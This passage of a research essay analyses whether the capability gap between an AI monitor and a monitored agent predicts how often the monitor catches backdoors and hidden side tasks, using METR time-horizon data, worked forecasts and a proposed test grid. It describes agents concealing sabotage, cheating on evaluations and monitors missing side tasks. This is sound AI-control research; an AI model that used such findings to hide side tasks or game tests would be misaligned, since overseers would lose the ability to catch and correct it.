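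For these reasons, one can't measure the effect of concealment just by subtracting the fall in detection of honest errors from the fall in detection of sabotage. In a fairer test, the same models would write both buggy and backdoored programs for the same problems, and the same monitors would read them at a 5% false positive rate. If the catch rate fell by 20 percentage points for honest bugs and 30 for backdoors as the models writing the programs got stronger, concealment would account for perhaps 10 points. The honest bugs would also have to pass the visible tests, or the monitors could find them in ways that don't work for backdoors.

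## Whether detection can be forecast from the gap

A company has to choose a monitor for its next model before it knows how well the monitor will perform. One aim in METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) is to establish scaling laws for automated monitors. A scaling law is an equation that predicts performance from something easier to measure, which here could be the capability gap.

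A usable forecast would have to be specific. An example would be that a monitor with a quarter of the agent's time horizon, reading only the agent's actions on software work, will catch between 45% and 75% of side tasks at a 5% false positive rate. The company needs the false positive rate to work out how many reviewers it needs. It also needs to know the kind of task, or it might apply a detection rate measured on a fruit-counting task to backdoored code.

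A company with one monitor and one new model needs an interval for that pair's catch rate, which is much harder to predict than the average of many pairs. Suppose researchers test 100 independent pairs, and the catch rates scatter around a fitted line with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. They would know the height of the line to within about 3 points near the middle of the data, but the next pair's catch rate could easily be 30 points away from the line.

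Researchers also have to test the forecast on pairs they left out of the fit, preferably newer ones, because companies would use it on newer models. None of the experiments described above fits a curve to older pairs and checks it against newer ones.

### Four possible predictors

| Predictor | Outcome | Models and range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | pAUC on backdoored code | 24 monitors, 0.36 to 32 billion parameters | Loose relationship |
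| Arena Elo | Win rate in four games | 14 models in both roles, 1103 to 1377 | Slopes differ from game to game |
| Time-horizon ratio | Percent uncaught at 5% false positives | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 | More uncaught at higher ratios |
| Score on separate samples of the same task | pAUC on backdoors by six models | 24 monitors, pAUC 0.028 to 0.803 | Monitors keep nearly the same order |

Parameter count predicted detection poorly in the closest thing to an out-of-range test. The first monitors Jha tested had at most 13 billion parameters, and a line fitted to their scores would have given little reason to expect a monitor twice as large to do well. Yet the two he added at 26 and 27 billion far outscored all of them, while the even larger OLMo-2-32B did not. Newer training, which parameter count doesn't reflect, probably explains part of the jump.

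Arena Elo is the only predictor with a complete equation. The curves fitted by Engels and colleagues convert any two Arena scores into a chance of winning, even for pairs of models that nobody has tried. Anyone could test the equation by having newer models play the same games. But even a correct prediction for Backdoor Code would be of limited use to a company, because the win rate in that game leaves out false positives and counts failed attempts as wins for the monitor.

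METR measured the more relevant outcome, detection with the false positive rate fixed at 5%. But it gives no equation or margin of error for predicting detection with a new pair of monitor and agent, and its finding covers only agents whose reasoning the monitor couldn't see.

A monitor's score on the monitoring task itself has so far been the best predictor of how well it detects. Jha's monitors ranked in nearly the same order in both of his tests (rank correlation 0.95), although the second test added new attackers but no new monitors. A monitor's rank is easier to predict than its detection level. Some monitors that beat chance on Jha's separate samples fell below chance in the main test.

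Researchers could extend this approach to the monitored model by measuring how hard it is to catch. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of an older model's side tasks and 40% of a newer model's. The odds of a catch have fallen from 1.5 to 0.67, a factor of 2.25. If another monitor catches 80% of the older model's side tasks, its odds are 4, and dividing by 2.25 gives predicted odds of 1.78 for the newer model, or a catch rate of 64%. This assumes the odds fall by the same factor for every monitor. The method also requires runs by the newer model, so a company could use it only once that model exists. A forecast based on the gap could be made earlier, using the expected capability of a model still in training.

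*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) describes a problem shared by the general measures, which is that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. One more point on a benchmark can be a trivial improvement or a large one. Such scores can still put models in roughly the right order, but calculating a gap means subtracting or dividing them. An agent with a one-hour horizon and a monitor with a 15-minute horizon have a ratio of 4, as do a 16-hour agent and a four-hour monitor, but the two differences in ability may not be equally large or affect detection equally.

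### The ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

Even where the time-horizon ratio is the right predictor, researchers can't measure it precisely for the strongest models. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the 228 tasks in the test take people 16 hours or longer. METR thinks the tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but that results in this range are not robust enough for precise comparisons or extrapolations.

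Suppose a company used GPT-5 to monitor Mythos Preview. METR's January 2026 table lists GPT-5's time horizon as 214 minutes. Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 16 hours, so the ratio of its horizon to GPT-5's is at least 16 × 60 / 214, or about 4.5. Across the interval for Mythos Preview's horizon, the ratio ranges from 2.4 to 15.

The two horizons come from different versions of METR's analysis. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks its results, records that METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after the January table and before it added Mythos Preview. METR says that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The tracker also still mentions a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, from the smaller set of tasks that METR used before. The choice of version changes the ratio considerably:

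| GPT-5's horizon | Ratio if Mythos Preview is at 8.5 hours | At 16 hours | At 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 214 minutes (January table) | 2.4 | 4.5 | 15 |
| 171 minutes (20% lower) | 3.0 | 5.6 | 19 |
| 137 minutes (older set of tasks) | 3.7 | 7.0 | 24 |

These figures still treat GPT-5's horizon as exact. To include its uncertainty, one can work with logarithms, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference. Let *w* be the natural logarithm of an interval's upper end divided by its lower end. If the errors in the two horizons are independent and roughly normal on this scale, then

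$$w_{\text{ratio}} = \sqrt{w_{\text{agent}}^2 + w_{\text{monitor}}^2}$$

For Mythos Preview, *w* is ln(55/8.5), or 1.87. If GPT-5's interval ran from half its estimated horizon to double it (an invented but plausible width), its *w* would be ln 4, or 1.39. The combined *w* would then be 2.33, and the ratio's interval would widen to about 1.9 to 19.

Some errors in METR's human task times don't affect the ratio between the two models' horizons. METR believes its times are probably too long, since the people it hires know less about a task than someone who does that work every day. If every time were 30% too long, both horizons would also be 30% too long, and the ratio would stay the same. Errors in only the longest tasks would change the ratio, because those tasks affect the stronger model's horizon but hardly affect GPT-5's.

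The problem is worse when the monitor is also near the limit of the test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because people have often only guessed how long the longest tasks take. If Opus 4.6 monitored Mythos Preview, the central estimate for the ratio of their horizons would be about 1.3. With independent errors, the interval for that ratio would run from about 0.25 to 5.5, so the horizons can't establish which model is stronger. METR could probably narrow this interval by resampling the tasks and recalculating both horizons each time, since both models attempted the same tasks.

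How much this matters depends on how fast detection falls as the ratio grows. Suppose, hypothetically, that a monitor catches 70% of side tasks at a ratio of 1 and loses 8 percentage points with each doubling. For GPT-5 and Mythos Preview, the forecast catch rate is then 53% at the central ratio of 4.5, and ranges from 60% to 38% over the interval of 2.4 to 15. Uncertainty about the slope adds to this, and adds more at larger ratios. If the loss per doubling could be between 5 and 11 points, the forecast runs from 59% to 46% at a ratio of 4.5, and from 40% to 4% at a ratio of 64.

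Cheating also makes the monitored model's horizon uncertain. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the horizon it measured depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as exploiting faults in the test. Suppose a model solves 45% of tasks of a certain length honestly and cheats its way through another 15%. Its success rate is 60% if the cheating counts and 45% if it doesn't, so its 50% horizon is above that length in the first case and below it in the second.

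METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for cheating. The measured gap therefore depends partly on how well monitoring works, which is what the gap is supposed to predict. If reviewers miss some cheating and count those runs as successes, METR overestimates the agent's time horizon and the ratio is too high, especially for models that are good at cheating unnoticed.

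### Longer tasks in the November update

METR's November 2026 update extended its tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

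*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that meant a 50% horizon of 40 hours and GPT-5 were the monitor, the ratio of Astra's horizon to GPT-5's would be about 11. This ratio is rough because it relies on a second-hand report and combines a horizon from the new tasks with one from the old. For a sound ratio, METR would need to measure both models on the same tasks.

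The same report puts the doubling time of the longest horizons at roughly 3.6 months. If the monitor and the monitored model were each the best available at release, and the monitor came out *t* months earlier, the estimated ratio of their horizons is 2 to the power of *t*/3.6. The ratio would be about 3 for a monitor six months older than the model, 10 for one a year older and 32 for one 18 months older. With a doubling time of four months, the figures would be 2.8, 8 and 23. The ratio would be larger for a small, cheap monitor, which would already trail the best models at release.

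If the trend continued, a company that always used a year-old frontier model as its monitor would thus face a ratio of about 10 every year. A forecast based only on that ratio could still miss changes in the company's catch rate, because a fixed gap gives a fixed catch rate only if the monitor and attacker slopes are equal.

The November results also raise doubts about what the horizon measures. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one test, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A monitor's work is more like weighing an argument than writing a program, and monitors in SHUSHCAST fairly often noticed the side task but did not find it suspicious enough. If coding ability continues to improve faster than judgement, a newer monitor may be worse at detection than its horizon implies. But an agent may also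 need judgement to hide a side task well, so the same weakness could limit both the agent and the monitor.

METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. This variation is less of a problem if it affects all models equally. If every model's horizon in some field were a tenth of its horizon on software, the ratios between models' horizons would be the same as for software. The ratios would differ if the monitored model had been trained much more in that field than the monitor.

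Even within software, a model's time horizon doesn't determine which tasks it can do. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If reading a transcript works similarly, a monitor may always be able to follow an agent's work on some tasks and never on others. An average catch rate would then poorly predict detection at a company whose agents do only one kind of work.

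### What breaks an extrapolation

A forecast can fit the tested models well and still fail on the next ones. Engels and colleagues allow for floors and ceilings in a model's skill, but they can't detect a ceiling that no tested model has reached, and their selection method then favours a straight line. Suppose a monitor's catch rate rises by 10 points each time its horizon doubles, but stops rising at four hours. Researchers who extrapolated from monitors below four hours would overestimate the catch rate of a 16-hour monitor by 20 points. A floor causes the opposite error, because a line fitted to monitors that can barely do the task is nearly flat and underestimates stronger ones, much as a line through Jha's first pool would have done.

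How practised the agents are also matters, and METR did little to improve its agents' performance at side tasks. If practice lowered every agent's catch rate by the same amount, the whole curve would shift down, and testing a few well-practised agents would be enough to correct it. If stronger agents gained more from practice, the curve would also become steeper. For example, practice might lower the catch rate by 5 points for a one-hour agent and by 25 points for a 16-hour agent. A forecast from unpractised agents would then be most wrong for the strongest agents, where an error would do the most harm. The current data are not enough to tell which of these would happen.

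A change in what the monitor can read may affect detection more than any realistic change in the gap. With GPT-5 as the agent, METR's average catch rate was 28 points higher when monitors could read its reasoning. On the invented line above, the ratio would have to fall by a factor of 11 to raise the catch rate by as much. Even if the monitor's access stays the same, the reasoning may become less informative, as OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. A curve fitted to earlier agents would then overestimate the catch rate for later ones.

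Harder tasks can also change how much monitors differ. Cotra puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours, only about 1.4 times GPT-5's. But on a harder test set from 2026, *Monitoring benchmark/Semi-automated red-teaming for AI control* reports catch rates of 71% for Opus 4.5, 11% for GPT-5 and 0% for GPT-5-nano. This is a steeper fall than general capability scores suggest, though the 0% is partly a result of how the set was selected, because GPT-5-nano's misses helped determine which items were included.

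### A test on newer models

To settle whether the gap is enough, researchers would need a full grid in which every monitor reads the work of every monitored model. The tasks would be the same throughout, and the threshold for each pair would allow the same false positive rate. With 12 monitors and 12 monitored models, ordered by release date, the 144 pairs could be divided like this:

| Monitors | Monitored models | Pairs | Purpose |
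|---|---|---|---|
| 8 older | 8 older | 64 | Fit the forecast |
| 8 older | 4 newer | 32 | Test it for a company that keeps its old monitor |
| 4 newer | 8 older | 32 | Test it for better monitors |
| 4 newer | 4 newer | 16 | Test it when both models improve |

Leaving out monitor-agent pairs at random would be a much easier test, because both models in a missing pair would still appear in other pairs. The fit would already reflect how good that monitor was and how hard that agent was to catch, which is information a company doesn't have when forecasting for a new model.

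The forecast could take a simple form:

$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = k + b\,\ln H_M - a\,\ln H_A$$

Here *c* is the catch rate, *H*<sub>M</sub> and *H*<sub>A</sub> are the horizons of the monitor and the monitored model, and *k*, *b* and *a* are numbers fitted to the older pairs. Setting *a* and *b* equal makes the forecast depend only on the ratio of the horizons. If this forecast predicts the newer pairs as well as one with separate slopes, the gap is enough to forecast detection. If separate slopes predict better, a company needs to know both models' capabilities. If neither does better than assuming that each old monitor will catch new models as often as it caught old ones, the horizons add nothing useful for a company that keeps its monitor. Researchers could repeat the comparison with Arena scores, or with scores on separate samples of the task.

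The monitors should read the same transcripts, so that differences between monitors can't come from different runs. Reusing transcripts also saves money. If each monitored model completed 1,000 innocent runs and 400 runs with a side task, the researchers would have to produce 16,800 transcripts, which the monitors would read about 200,000 times in all.

The number of tasks matters more than the number of runs, because runs of the same task tend to get similar scores. With *n* runs in total, *m* runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same task, the data are worth roughly

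$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. If ρ is 0.3, then 1,000 innocent runs spread over ten tasks are worth only about 33. The true false positive rate behind a supposed 5% threshold could be as high as 12%. The same number of runs over 200 tasks is worth about 455, and the true rate would probably be between 3% and 7%.

Each agent should do the tasks once with ordinary instructions and once after a serious effort to get its best performance at side tasks. Monitors should read the transcripts with and without the agent's reasoning. They should also get the same help with their prompts, since wording alone can change a weak monitor's results severalfold. Researchers would then fit a separate forecast for each condition. If the slopes were similar across conditions and only *k* changed, a few new runs would be enough to adapt the forecast to another setting. If the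 slopes differed, each setting would need its own grid.

The researchers would have to publish their predictions, with intervals, before running the newer models. They should calculate those intervals using models, not pairs of models, as the independent units, because predictions for pairs that share a model tend to be wrong together. In an earlier draft, Jha treated pairs as independent, which made differences between model families look significant. The differences disappeared when he used a test that accounted for the shared models.

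For the same reason, the 32 pairs of older monitors and newer monitored models provide little more than four independent tests. If the 90% intervals are accurate, the results for all four newer models will fall inside them about 66% of the time. If the intervals really cover only 70% of outcomes, all four will still fall inside about 24% of the time. Researchers could detect a badly wrong forecast with one grid, but they would need several generations of models to find out whether the intervals are accurate.
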